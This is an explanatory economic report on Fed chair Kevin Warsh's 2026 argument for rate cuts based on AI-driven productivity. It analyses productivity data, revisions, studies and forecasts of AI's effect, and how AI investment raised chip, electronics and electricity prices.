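Warren asked how much more families would pay if the Fed cut rates in the hope of an AI boom that never came. Warsh gave a single answer to this and five other questions, writing that "America's economic potential is accelerating" and that he would rely on the best available data. She also asked how he could favor cuts with core inflation at 2.8 percent when he had been hawkish as a Fed governor, a period when core inflation averaged about 1.8 percent. He replied that he believed in reforming how the Fed collects and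 interprets data. Warnock asked when Warsh would vote for a rate increase, and Warsh said that he did not generally believe in forward guidance, the practice of signaling future decisions.

Warsh has a decent case for refusing to give forward guidance. He told the committee that officials who publish forecasts hold on to them too long, and that this compounded the Fed's mistake on inflation in 2021 and 2022. But Blunt Rochester wasn't asking for a forecast. An official can say what evidence would change their mind without predicting that it will appear, and doing so makes it easier to abandon a mistaken view.

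On April 28, Warren, Reed and six other Democrats (2026) wrote to Warsh that many of his answers were unclear or incomplete and asked for new ones by the next morning. In July, after taking office, he again avoided senators' questions about AI's effect on inflation, according to *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump* (Rugaber, 2026).

### Whether the caution changes the case for cuts

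Reporters drew different conclusions from the testimony. Semafor's *Senators question Warsh’s case for rate cuts* (2026) said he had "doubled down" on his reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *Warsh Pledges Independence But Dodges Questions on Rates* (2026) stressed that he gave few specifics and avoided questions about where rates were headed in the near term. Both descriptions are accurate, because he repeated his premise about supply but left out the conclusion about rates.

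Despite his caution, Warsh did not withdraw his case for cuts. He was as sure as ever that the economy's potential was rising, but he admitted that he didn't know by how much. That is an important concession, because the Fed can't decide how far to cut rates knowing only that potential is rising.

Warsh did not clearly postpone his case for lower rates either. His point about delays in monetary policy is an argument for acting before the gains show up in the data, much like his 2025 warning that officials who look backward would be late in easing. He set no standard of proof, even when Blunt Rochester asked him in writing for one. The decision would rest on the judgment of officials, who would reverse course if they turned out to be wrong.

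Reversing a mistaken cut would take longer than Warsh implied when he spoke of calling the flag. By his own figures, a rate change takes six to twelve months to affect the economy, so even if officials recognized the mistake as soon as its effects appeared, one to two years would pass between the cut and the effect of the correcting increase. Warsh had told the committee earlier in the hearing that once inflation takes hold, it is "more expensive and harder to bring it down." With inflation already above target for five years, this was a strong reason to demand more evidence before cutting.

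Warsh could have replied that waiting would needlessly reduce employment if AI had already raised potential output, but that argument would have fit poorly with his view that the economy was close to full employment.

The Council on Foreign Relations noted that policymakers had not yet settled how a supply-side boom should affect interest rates, and that Warsh might have to raise them if inflation picked up again. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, reminded the hearing that a Fed chair has to win over a majority of a twelve-member committee. In practice, Warsh would have to persuade six other members that AI justified a rate cut.

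## What the productivity figures showed in 2026 and how much was due to AI

American workers produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth was faster than in the decade before the pandemic, but about the same as the average since 1947. Surveys suggest that AI had added at most about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth by mid-2025, and probably less. The figures fit Warsh's premise that AI raises what the economy can produce, but they would look much the same if most of the gain came from new equipment, cautious hiring or shifts between industries.

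### Growth by quarter

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour in nonfarm business, which accounts for about three quarters of GDP and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. The table gives growth at annual rates, in percent, with an earlier estimate beside the most recent one.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −2.1 | about −0.9 |
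| Q2 2025 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6 | – |

The later estimates for Q2 2025 to Q1 2026 come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector*, as of August 2026. The later estimate for Q1 2025 is calculated from those figures and growth over the whole year. The last two rows include data from the November release, as reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

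Productivity growth over four quarters slowed during 2026, from 2.9 percent in the first quarter to 2.1 percent in the third, despite the apparent acceleration to 3.6 percent in the last row. It slowed as the very strong third quarter of 2025 dropped out of the comparison. The next table compares the latest year with longer periods, using the Atlantic Council's range for the computer boom and the bureau's figures for the rest.

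| Period | Productivity growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2025 | 2.2 |
| 1996 to 2004 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to Q3 2026 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period but has not matched the 1990s boom. An extra 0.7 points a year would still leave output per hour about 7 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be.

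Interest rates, though, depend on total potential output, which also reflects how many hours people work, and hours rose only 0.4 percent in 2025. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, the San Francisco Fed's regular review of the economy, put GDP growth at 2.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, in line with the bank's estimate of a 2 percent trend. Warsh had warned in 2025 that the Fed might be slow to notice if potential growth was 3 percent instead of 2, but the San Francisco Fed still estimated it at 2 percent, even with the better productivity figures.

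Faster growth in labor costs also counted against Warsh's case. Unit labor costs rose 1.2 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported by investingLive, and 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. Slower productivity growth explains roughly two thirds of the acceleration, and faster pay growth explains the rest.

### How a revision changes the growth rate

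The bureau doesn't observe productivity. It divides an estimate of output by an estimate of hours, so in growth terms:

1 + productivity growth = (1 + output growth) / (1 + hours growth)

For the third quarter of 2025, the bureau first estimated output growth at 5.4 percent and hours growth at 0.5 percent. Dividing 1.054 by 1.005 gives 1.049, or productivity growth of 4.9 percent. In March 2026 the bureau cut its estimate of hours growth to 0.2 percent, and the same calculation then gives 5.2 percent. The table shows this revision and two others, all in percent at annual rates. Small mismatches come from rounding.

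| Quarter | Date of estimate | Output | Hours | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | January 8 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Q3 2025 | March 5 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Q4 2025 | March 5 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Q4 2025 | March 24 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Q1 2026 | May 7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Q1 2026 | June 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Statisticians cut their estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by a full percentage point in under three weeks because they had lowered their estimate of output, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). They cut the estimate for the first quarter of 2026 by half a point for the same reason, according to Quartz (2026), but by August it was back at 0.8%.

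Annualizing quarterly growth magnifies small errors. Productivity that grows at an annual rate of 3.6 percent rises about 0.9 percent in a quarter. If statisticians overstate the quarter's output by 0.1 percent, the annual rate comes out about 0.4 percentage points too high.

Revisions can change even full-year productivity growth a lot. In January 2026, the official figure for the year to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9 percent. By August, it was 2.5 percent in FRED. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the annual update of its payroll survey had lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. The output estimates did not change, so estimated output per hour rose.

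That revision of 0.6 points is as large as many estimates of AI's yearly effect. It gives some support to Warsh's complaint that a central bank relying on early data will notice a boom late, since early data also missed the start of the 1990s boom. But productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 was revised down from 2.8 to 1.6 percent, so a rate cut based on the first estimate would have responded to a figure that was too high. Averages over many years change less. The March update raised average growth since late 2019 only from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

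### Why a few strong quarters settle little

Suppose the data needed no revision at all. The later estimates for the seven quarters above (with 3.6 for the last) average 2.4 percent, but they range from about −0.9 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If these swings were random and independent, the margin of error on the average would be:

2 × 2.1 / √7 ≈ 1.6 points

The true trend could then be 1.5 percent, the pace before the pandemic, or 3 percent, as fast as in the 1990s boom. On the same assumptions, it would take about 18 quarters to be reasonably sure that trend growth had risen by a lasting one point, longer than a Fed chair's four-year term. In practice, a weak quarter often follows a strong one, which would shorten the wait, but business cycles would lengthen it.

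Productivity varies with the business cycle because, when orders pick up, companies first get more out of their existing staff and hire only once they expect the increase to last. In the third quarter of 2025, output grew at a rate of 5.4 percent with almost no growth in hours. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) connected the jump in productivity to heavy business investment in AI. AI may have let companies do without new staff, but companies unsure about tariffs and demand would also have put off hiring, which would have produced the same productivity figures.

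Workers also produce more when they have more equipment. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, economists split the growth of output per hour into two parts:

labor productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Labor's share of output fell to a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, leaving nearly half for capital. At that share, if equipment per hour worked grows 3 percent a year instead of 2, labor productivity grows almost half a point faster without any improvement in technology or organization. Total factor productivity excludes this effect and would be a better test of Warsh's premise, but the bureau publishes it annually, and the 2026 figure wasn't due until 2027.

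For Li, a key question was whether the recent gains were lasting benefits of AI or a temporary boost from investment and from using workers and machines more intensively. The two overlap because AI servers are themselves an investment. But a gain that comes only from adding servers ends when companies stop adding them, while a better way of running a hospital or a bank keeps its value.

Average productivity can rise even when nobody becomes more productive. If an economy splits its hours equally between software, which produces $100 an hour, and restaurants, which produce $30, the average is $65. If restaurants then lay off staff and their share of hours falls to 45 percent, the average rises to $68.50, an increase of more than 5 percent. Something like this happened in 2020, when restaurants and hotels closed.

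That episode still affects the official averages. In January 2026, The Productivity Institute, a British research organization, put American productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year since the end of 2019 but only 1.3 percent since early 2021. Writers can therefore support or dispute claims of a boom by choosing a different starting date.

The timing of productivity growth is the best evidence in these figures on whether AI caused it, and it doesn't much support that explanation. Productivity fell 1.5 percent in 2022, then grew 2.1 percent in 2023, 2.9 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to FRED. If AI were the main cause, growth should have risen as the tools improved and spread, but it was highest in 2024, when the tools were much weaker and fewer people used them. Part of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was probably a rebound from the drop in 2022. AI's contribution could still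 have been rising as the rebound faded, but the totals can't show that.

The weakness of manufacturing fits an AI explanation somewhat better. Factory productivity grew only 0.4 percent a year from late 2019 to the end of 2025, so most of the improvement must have come from services and other industries, where more people work at desks. But the bureau warns that the two series are not directly comparable because it measures manufacturing output differently.

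### Studies of workers and firms

Researchers can identify AI's effect much more convincingly within a workplace, where they can compare people who have the tools with people who don't. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little.

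This is strong evidence about one job, in which customers repeatedly ask similar questions and managers can count the results. The tool was primitive by 2026 standards, so the same job might show a bigger gain today. But output is harder to count in most jobs, and it is unclear how far the result applies to nurses or construction managers.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) covered many more jobs in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records. AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but the study found no significant effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours through 2024. Employers may have kept the benefit, or workers may not have produced much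 in the time they saved.

In a study published by the St. Louis Fed, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked a representative sample of US working-age adults how much time AI saved them. They estimated that by August 2025 AI was saving 1.6 percent of all work hours, which could have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or nearly half a point a year. Productivity was growing about 0.9 points a year faster than in the 2010s, so on this estimate AI could explain around half of the pickup.

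That is best read as an upper limit for 2025, because it assumes that people use the time they save for additional work and that they know how much they save. An experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, casts doubt on whether people know this. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about the far more capable tools of late 2026. The programmers' mistake is more worrying, because surveys of time saved rely on people's own estimates.

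### Why time saved need not raise national output

A large saving on one task shrinks quickly when spread over the whole economy. Suppose 40 percent of workers use AI for a tenth of their work and finish that part 30 percent faster. The saving is:

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.2 percent of all hours

Even this may not show up in the statistics. A salaried employee who finishes a report early and reads the news for the rest of the afternoon has worked the same hours and produced the same report. If she writes a second report instead, it may have to wait because her manager can review only one a day. If two rival companies both use AI to write better advertisements, each may only keep the customers it would otherwise have lost to the other.

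Some real gains also go unmeasured. If AI helps a doctor make better diagnoses in the same number of appointments, patients are better off, but measured output may not change. Such gains do little to support Warsh's argument, because they don't lower the prices the Fed is trying to control.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Companies have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and develop new products before they benefit from the technology. This work takes working hours, but national accounts mostly don't count the results as investment.

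A hypothetical company has 100 employees who make 1,000 units a year. It assigns five of them to reorganize its work around AI, and output falls to 950. Measured productivity drops 5 percent, although the company has also developed a valuable new way of working. The next year the five return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 1,080 units. Measured productivity jumps almost 14 percent, but the company is only 8 percent more productive than when it started. On a graph, the dip followed by the steep rise looks like a J.

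When the economists counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American total factor productivity in 2017 was nearly 16 percent above the official figure. Paul David described a similar pattern in his history of electric power, which Greenspan relied on.

The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from modest productivity figures that AI has failed. It is much weaker evidence for a coming boom, because it can fit almost any data. Weak growth can be interpreted as the dip and strong growth as the payoff, and the theory doesn't specify when the dip should end. Productivity has also grown faster since 2023 than it did on average in the 2010s, which doesn't fit a dip unless something else was pushing growth up.

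It also does little to support lower rates now. During the dip, the uncounted output consists of training and new procedures, which households can't buy, and inflation rises at this stage in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model.

### Forecasts of AI's contribution

Forecasters often start by estimating the total gain from AI as the share of the economy's work that it takes over or assists, times the average saving on that work. They then spread that gain over the years that adoption will take.

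Daron Acemoglu's forecast from 2024 is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the method clearly. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use in 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent, total factor productivity rises by less than 0.7 percent over the decade:

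0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, too little for the Fed to notice. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had forecast 1.5 points a year, assuming companies would adopt AI widely. Acemoglu drew his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and AI systems can now do much more of the work he expected to remain too hard for them. His formula would give about 0.6 points a year if AI affected 20 percent of tasks and cut the cost of each by 30 percent, and 1.5 points if it affected 40 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 40 percent.

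Later forecasts still disagree widely. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise the level of productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035. It expected AI's contribution to annual productivity growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, because companies would adopt AI gradually. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) forecast a contribution of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries such as the United States, depending on how fast AI spreads and how much more it becomes able to do.

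The AI company Anthropic published a higher figure in November 2025. It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them within ten years. It later lowered this to about one point to account for tasks that Claude fails at. Anthropic sells AI, its method leaves out the time people spend checking results outside the conversation, and people choose to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. But the estimate also ignores the considerable improvement in AI after 2025.

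| Forecast | Points a year | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI is profitable in under 5 percent of tasks |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.2 at its peak | Companies adopt AI gradually |
| OECD economists, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | Low end slow adoption, high end fast adoption and wider abilities |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8, later about 1 | The whole economy adopts AI within ten years |

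The figures are not strictly comparable, because Acemoglu and Penn Wharton forecast total factor productivity and the others forecast labor productivity, which also rises when companies buy more equipment. Still, most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do and how soon. That depends only partly on better AI models, because a hospital or an insurance company can take years to change how it works even when the technology is ready.

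All four forecasts are based mainly on AI making existing work cheaper. They could be far too low if AI also greatly speeds up research, as Warsh thinks it might. But new drugs and materials need testing and factories before they add to output, so this possibility is more relevant to growth in the 2030s than to interest rates in 2026.

### Warsh's November verdict

At a Fed conference in San Francisco on productivity and jobs on November 16, Warsh said that productivity growth had been reasonably strong, "but it hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside" (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). Technology executives at the conference described major gains at their companies (Brown, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, 2026).

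The data support Warsh's remark. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent over a year is close to the long-run average and below the pace of 1996 to 2004, and the quarterly figures vary too much to show a new trend. The remark was more cautious than his written answers to the Senate in the spring, in which he said that America's economic potential "is accelerating".

Mary Daly, the San Francisco Fed's president, had reached a similar view four days earlier. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (2026), she compared AI with electrification and the internet and said that "right now it doesn't look quite there". But her chart showed ten-year averages, which would hide a recent boom. If AI had added one percentage point to growth in each of the past three years, the ten-year average would have risen by only 0.3 points.

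Later revisions could still change this conclusion. If the bureau raised productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 by 0.6 percentage points, as it did for the same period a year earlier, the figure would rise from 2.1 to 2.7 percent, within the range of the 1990s boom. A downward revision of the same size would put it at 1.5 percent, the pace before the pandemic.

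## AI investment as a source of inflation in 2026

AI investment pushed up American prices in 2026, most visibly those of computers and phones. It probably added only about 0.2 percentage points to overall inflation directly, much less than energy did. But the building boom also added to demand across the economy, and in October Warsh acknowledged that AI was affecting demand before supply. He had argued in July that a one-time rise in prices need not become inflation. That argument is reasonable when the rise comes from a shortage of memory chips, but weaker when it comes from a general increase in spending, especially after more than five years of inflation above the Fed's target.

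### Why demand stays ahead of supply

A data center adds to demand before it adds to supply. The period of extra demand would be short if companies built all their centers at once, but their spending keeps growing. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion on capital investments in 2024, and forecasts for 2027 approach $1 trillion.

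Suppose spending on data centers doubles twice and then levels off. Each center opens the year after companies pay for it, and every $100 billion of finished centers lets the economy produce an extra $25 billion a year. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, ignoring wear and tear.

| Year | Spending on building | Finished centers | Extra output they allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
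| 2 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 75 |
| 4 | 400 | 700 | 175 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,100 | 275 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,500 | 375 |
| 7 | 400 | 1,900 | 475 |

The extra supply overtakes the extra demand only in year seven, four years after spending stops growing. If the data centers were twice as productive, this would happen in year five. Warsh's expectation that AI will add more to supply than to demand could therefore take longer than a Fed chair's term to come true.

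Estimates of the extra demand vary widely. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment accounted for about 65 percent of American economic growth over three quarters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). With growth of about 2 percent a year, that would be 1.3 percentage points, several times the "few tenths" Warsh guessed at his confirmation hearing. Slok noted that the true share is probably somewhat smaller, because companies buy many of the chips abroad.

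The net effect is also smaller because other investment has weakened. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compared the $1 trillion with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion and concluded that AI could soon account for around a fifth of the total. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen.

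His figures also roughly indicate AI's share of investment growth. If total investment keeps pace with an economy growing 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, it rises by about $275 billion a year. The five companies' spending would rise by about $267 billion a year between 2024 and 2027, equal to nearly all of that increase. The true share is lower, since the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. Still, the comparison suggests that AI has largely replaced other investment, which is why the Minneapolis Fed described its effect on the economy as only moderate heating.

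That offset may not last. High interest rates are one reason home building is weak, so a rate cut could revive it while data center spending was still growing. The Fed would then be adding to demand in the sector whose weakness had been offsetting the demand from AI investment.

### From data centers to phones and computers

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Manufacturers make it from the same kind of silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, so each one it uses for AI memory leaves one fewer for other devices. According to Levin, high-bandwidth memory takes up a massive amount of the industry's wafer space.

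For example, suppose factories process 100 wafers a month and AI's share rises from 20 to 40. Ordinary memory falls from 80 wafers to 60, a quarter less. If a 1 percent higher price reduces purchases by only about half a percent, because a phone can't work without memory, the price has to rise until buyers want a quarter less:

new price / old price = (60/80)^(−1/0.5) ≈ 1.78

A 78 percent rise in the price of memory makes a phone about 12 percent more expensive to produce if memory is 15 percent of its cost. For a cheap phone in which memory is 25 percent of the cost, the increase is nearly 20 percent.

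Actual phone prices rose by similar amounts. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, found an average increase of 15 percent worldwide, according to Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026). Nine days earlier, Sky TG24's *Smartphone, boom dei prezzi* (2026) had cited a Counterpoint estimate that retail prices had risen 20 percent so far that year. Shipments in the third quarter were 20 percent lower than a year earlier and the lowest since 2012. The fall in shipments supports the shortage explanation, since a surge in demand for phones would have raised both prices and sales.

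U.S. consumer prices for computers and related equipment rose 9.7 percent in the year to September, and the increase was getting faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) covers the three months to October, over which that pace amounts to a rise of about 5.7 percent. Phone prices rose by a record amount in October, which may partly reflect Apple's launch of the iPhone Duo that month.

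Import prices for computers and semiconductors rose even more. They were 26.5 percent higher in October than a year earlier, the largest increase since records began in the 1990s, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October* (2026), which cites a social media post by The Kobeissi Letter. Much of this equipment goes into data centers, so households won't pay the whole increase directly. Official import prices exclude tariffs, so tariffs can't directly explain the rise.

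Price increases in other countries also suggest a cause other than American tariffs. In India, inflation in information and communication equipment rose from 4.94 percent in September to 7.75 percent in October. Its finance ministry blamed a chip shortage caused by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Driven Chip Shortage Pushes Up Consumer Electronics Prices in India* (2026).

Data centers also compete with households for electricity. As their demand grows, utilities may have to run more expensive power plants and build new lines, and other customers can end up paying part of the cost. American electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October, the most in six months. Builders also need copper for wiring and power equipment, and the Minneapolis Fed noted that demand from data centers was raising the cost of construction materials. Higher material costs affect consumers more slowly, through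 the cost of homes, factories and power lines.

### How much of the inflation was due to AI

PCE inflation was 4.1 percent over the year to May 2026, or 3.4 percent excluding energy and many foods. Federal Reserve staff attributed the rise in inflation from a year earlier to past tariffs, higher energy and input costs from the conflict in the Middle East, and the surge in demand from AI, according to the minutes of the July meeting. They attributed the faster rise in the prices of goods other than food and energy largely to tariffs and AI.

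A rough calculation shows how large AI's direct effect could be. Suppose computers and phones make up 1 percent of household spending and electricity 2.5 percent. Suppose also that AI added 3 percent to electricity prices and 15 percent to electronics prices, because electronics prices rose about 10 percent when they would normally have fallen about 5 percent.

| Item | Share of spending, percent | Price increase due to AI, percent | Added to inflation, points |
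|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and phones | 1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Electricity | 2.5 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Total | 3.5 | – | 0.23 |

Even if the true figure were twice as high, AI's direct effect would explain less than a quarter of the 2.1 points by which inflation exceeded the target in May.

Energy contributed more to inflation than AI investment did. Prices had been rising faster since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, according to the Daily Herald. The gap between total inflation and inflation without food and energy, a rough measure of the direct effect of food and energy prices, was 0.7 percentage points in May. This measure misses the effect of higher fuel costs on the price of flights and deliveries. Gasoline was still a main cause of inflation in September, when consumer prices were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Global News' *U.S. Inflation worsened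 last month to 3.7% as midterm elections near* (2026).

Tariffs probably also raised inflation more than AI did, but it is harder to tell when. If tariffs add 8 percent to the cost of imports that make up a tenth of household spending, and sellers pass on all of it, prices rise 0.8 percent in total. Sellers may spread that increase over two years or more, so tariffs could still have been adding several tenths of a percentage point to inflation in 2026.

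AI's indirect effect is harder to estimate. If AI lifts total spending by 0.3 percent and each extra percent of demand adds 0.2 points to inflation, the effect is only 0.06 points. Using Slok's figure of 1.3 instead of 0.3 gives about 0.26 points. The indirect effect could range from negligible to slightly larger than the direct one. It also affects the prices of services such as restaurants and repairs, which worry Fed officials more because they tend to fall slowly.

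### What other Fed officials thought

By the middle of 2026, many of Warsh's colleagues thought AI was adding to inflation. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said the AI buildout was increasing demand for certain goods and electricity, and that higher costs were starting to affect prices. At the June meeting, many officials expected this pressure on technology and electricity prices to continue, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes* (2026). Several also noted that firms were reluctant to raise prices for fear of losing customers, which may have slowed the spread of higher prices.

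Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that AI's impact on productivity was still unclear, but "its effect on prices is not." She was right about the direction of the price effect, and electronics prices are much better evidence of AI's influence than the productivity figures. But the effect on prices could still be small, so her remark doesn't settle how far interest rates should respond.

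Austan Goolsbee worried more about the indirect effect. In October, he warned of "spillover" from AI into unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*, 2026). On November 19, he said that AI investment was contributing to possible overheating and indirectly raising the price of services (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026). If he is right, new memory factories won't solve the problem, because the prices of services such as restaurant meals depend on local wages and customers' spending.

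Many officials at the October meeting said that demand from the AI buildout was still straining supply and raising the prices of technology-related consumer goods, according to minutes published on November 18. Several saw pressure spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction". A "vast majority" feared that inflation could persist even if gas prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI faded (Rugaber 2026, *Fed minutes*).

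This last concern partly supports Warsh, since it implies that AI was not the main cause of high inflation. But it also means the Fed could not expect the end of the building boom alone to return inflation to 2 percent.

### Warsh's reply

Senators asked Warsh about his colleagues' views in July 2026, during his first testimony to Congress as chair. He called the disagreement "one of the good family fights", according to Axios. He accepted that demand from AI was raising chip prices and would probably raise measured prices. But he expected supply to increase in response, and said it was "up to the Federal Reserve" whether a one-time change in prices became inflation.

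He might have meant either of two supply responses. High memory prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which would bring those prices down. AI could also make workers throughout the economy more productive, which would restrain prices in general. The first response is much more predictable. Micron and SK hynix, two large memory makers, already had new factories under way for 2027 and 2028, while Warsh told the senators that policymakers were still largely guessing when the broader productivity gains would come.

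Warsh went further in October, when he said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that AI was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). He also said that the investment boom was spreading beyond AI, lifting growth and adding to price pressure in the near term. He still expected faster productivity growth over the medium term but warned that the path would be "very bumpy".

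In Bangkok, Warsh made a substantial concession by accepting his critics' point about the order of the demand and supply effects. At his confirmation hearing he had compared only their sizes. If the boom was also spreading to other industries, the offset that McKay had described in August was probably getting weaker. A month later, Warsh did not mention inflation in his speech on AI at the San Francisco Fed, according to the Associated Press.

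### When the Fed can ignore a price increase

The case for ignoring a one-time price increase is partly that a rate change takes six to twelve months to work, by Warsh's estimate. If the increase is over by then, higher rates reduce output and employment without preventing it. The case also depends on people continuing to expect low inflation, a point Jefferson made about tariffs.

The AI price increases looked ongoing. Computer prices were rising faster in the autumn than over the previous year, and import prices for computers and chips had been above their year-earlier level for seven straight months. More memory factories were not due until 2027 and 2028, so the memory shortage could easily last longer than a rate change takes to work. Almazora (2026) reports in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* that Fed officials were increasingly treating the AI boom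 as a lasting source of inflation.

The right response to rising prices also depends on their cause. When a war makes oil scarce, prices rise and output falls, so raising interest rates reduces inflation but lowers output further. Strong demand raises both prices and output, so a central bank can restrain both without that tradeoff. AI investment makes memory chips scarce, which affects phone buyers much as an oil shock would. But its effect on the economy as a whole is more like that of strong demand, so Warsh's argument applies much less well.

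Under the Taylor rule, ignoring AI's direct effect of 0.23 points on inflation makes the prescribed interest rate about 0.35 points lower, a little more than one ordinary quarter-point move. The extra demand from AI raises the prescribed rate by 0.15 points if AI adds 0.3 percent to total spending, or by 0.65 points if it adds 1.3 percent. Warsh therefore has a decent case for holding rates slightly lower than measured inflation would suggest, but that case doesn't justify ignoring the extra demand or cutting rates.

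His case also gets weaker each time the Fed uses it, because people who have lived through several one-time price increases start to expect more. Consumer prices rose 22.0 percent in the five years to October 2026, or about 4.1 percent a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026), so households have good reason to doubt that the next increase will be a one-time event.

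Paulson said in March that, because inflation was above target, she would give more weight to the risk of overheating than policymakers needed to in the 1990s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Paulson Says Productivity Gains From AI Still to Be Seen* (2026).

Wage growth was the best evidence for Warsh's case. Most officials at the October meeting judged it "broadly consistent" with 2 percent inflation, so raises were not yet large enough to keep inflation high. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, took this to mean that wages were falling behind prices. If so, workers may later seek raises to catch up, and the Fed would have to act before it knew whether they would get them.

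Donovan also doubted that higher rates could reduce AI demand much. He thought the Fed could offset that demand only by causing "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that respond to interest rates. Lichtenberg took these to be people with mortgages, car loans and credit card debt, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff. This is a good argument for a limited response, though higher rates do affect some AI companies. Borrowing costs had risen sharply for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and depends heavily on debt, and Warsh said in October that the September rate increase was already making investors more selective about technology.

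Ignoring one-time price changes would also limit what Warsh could claim later. Computer and phone prices may fall when the new memory factories open, temporarily lowering measured inflation. If the Fed disregards the 2026 increase because it comes from a temporary shortage, it should also disregard the decrease when the shortage ends, and not treat it as a reason to cut interest rates.

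## The Fed's review of its data and models, June to December 2026

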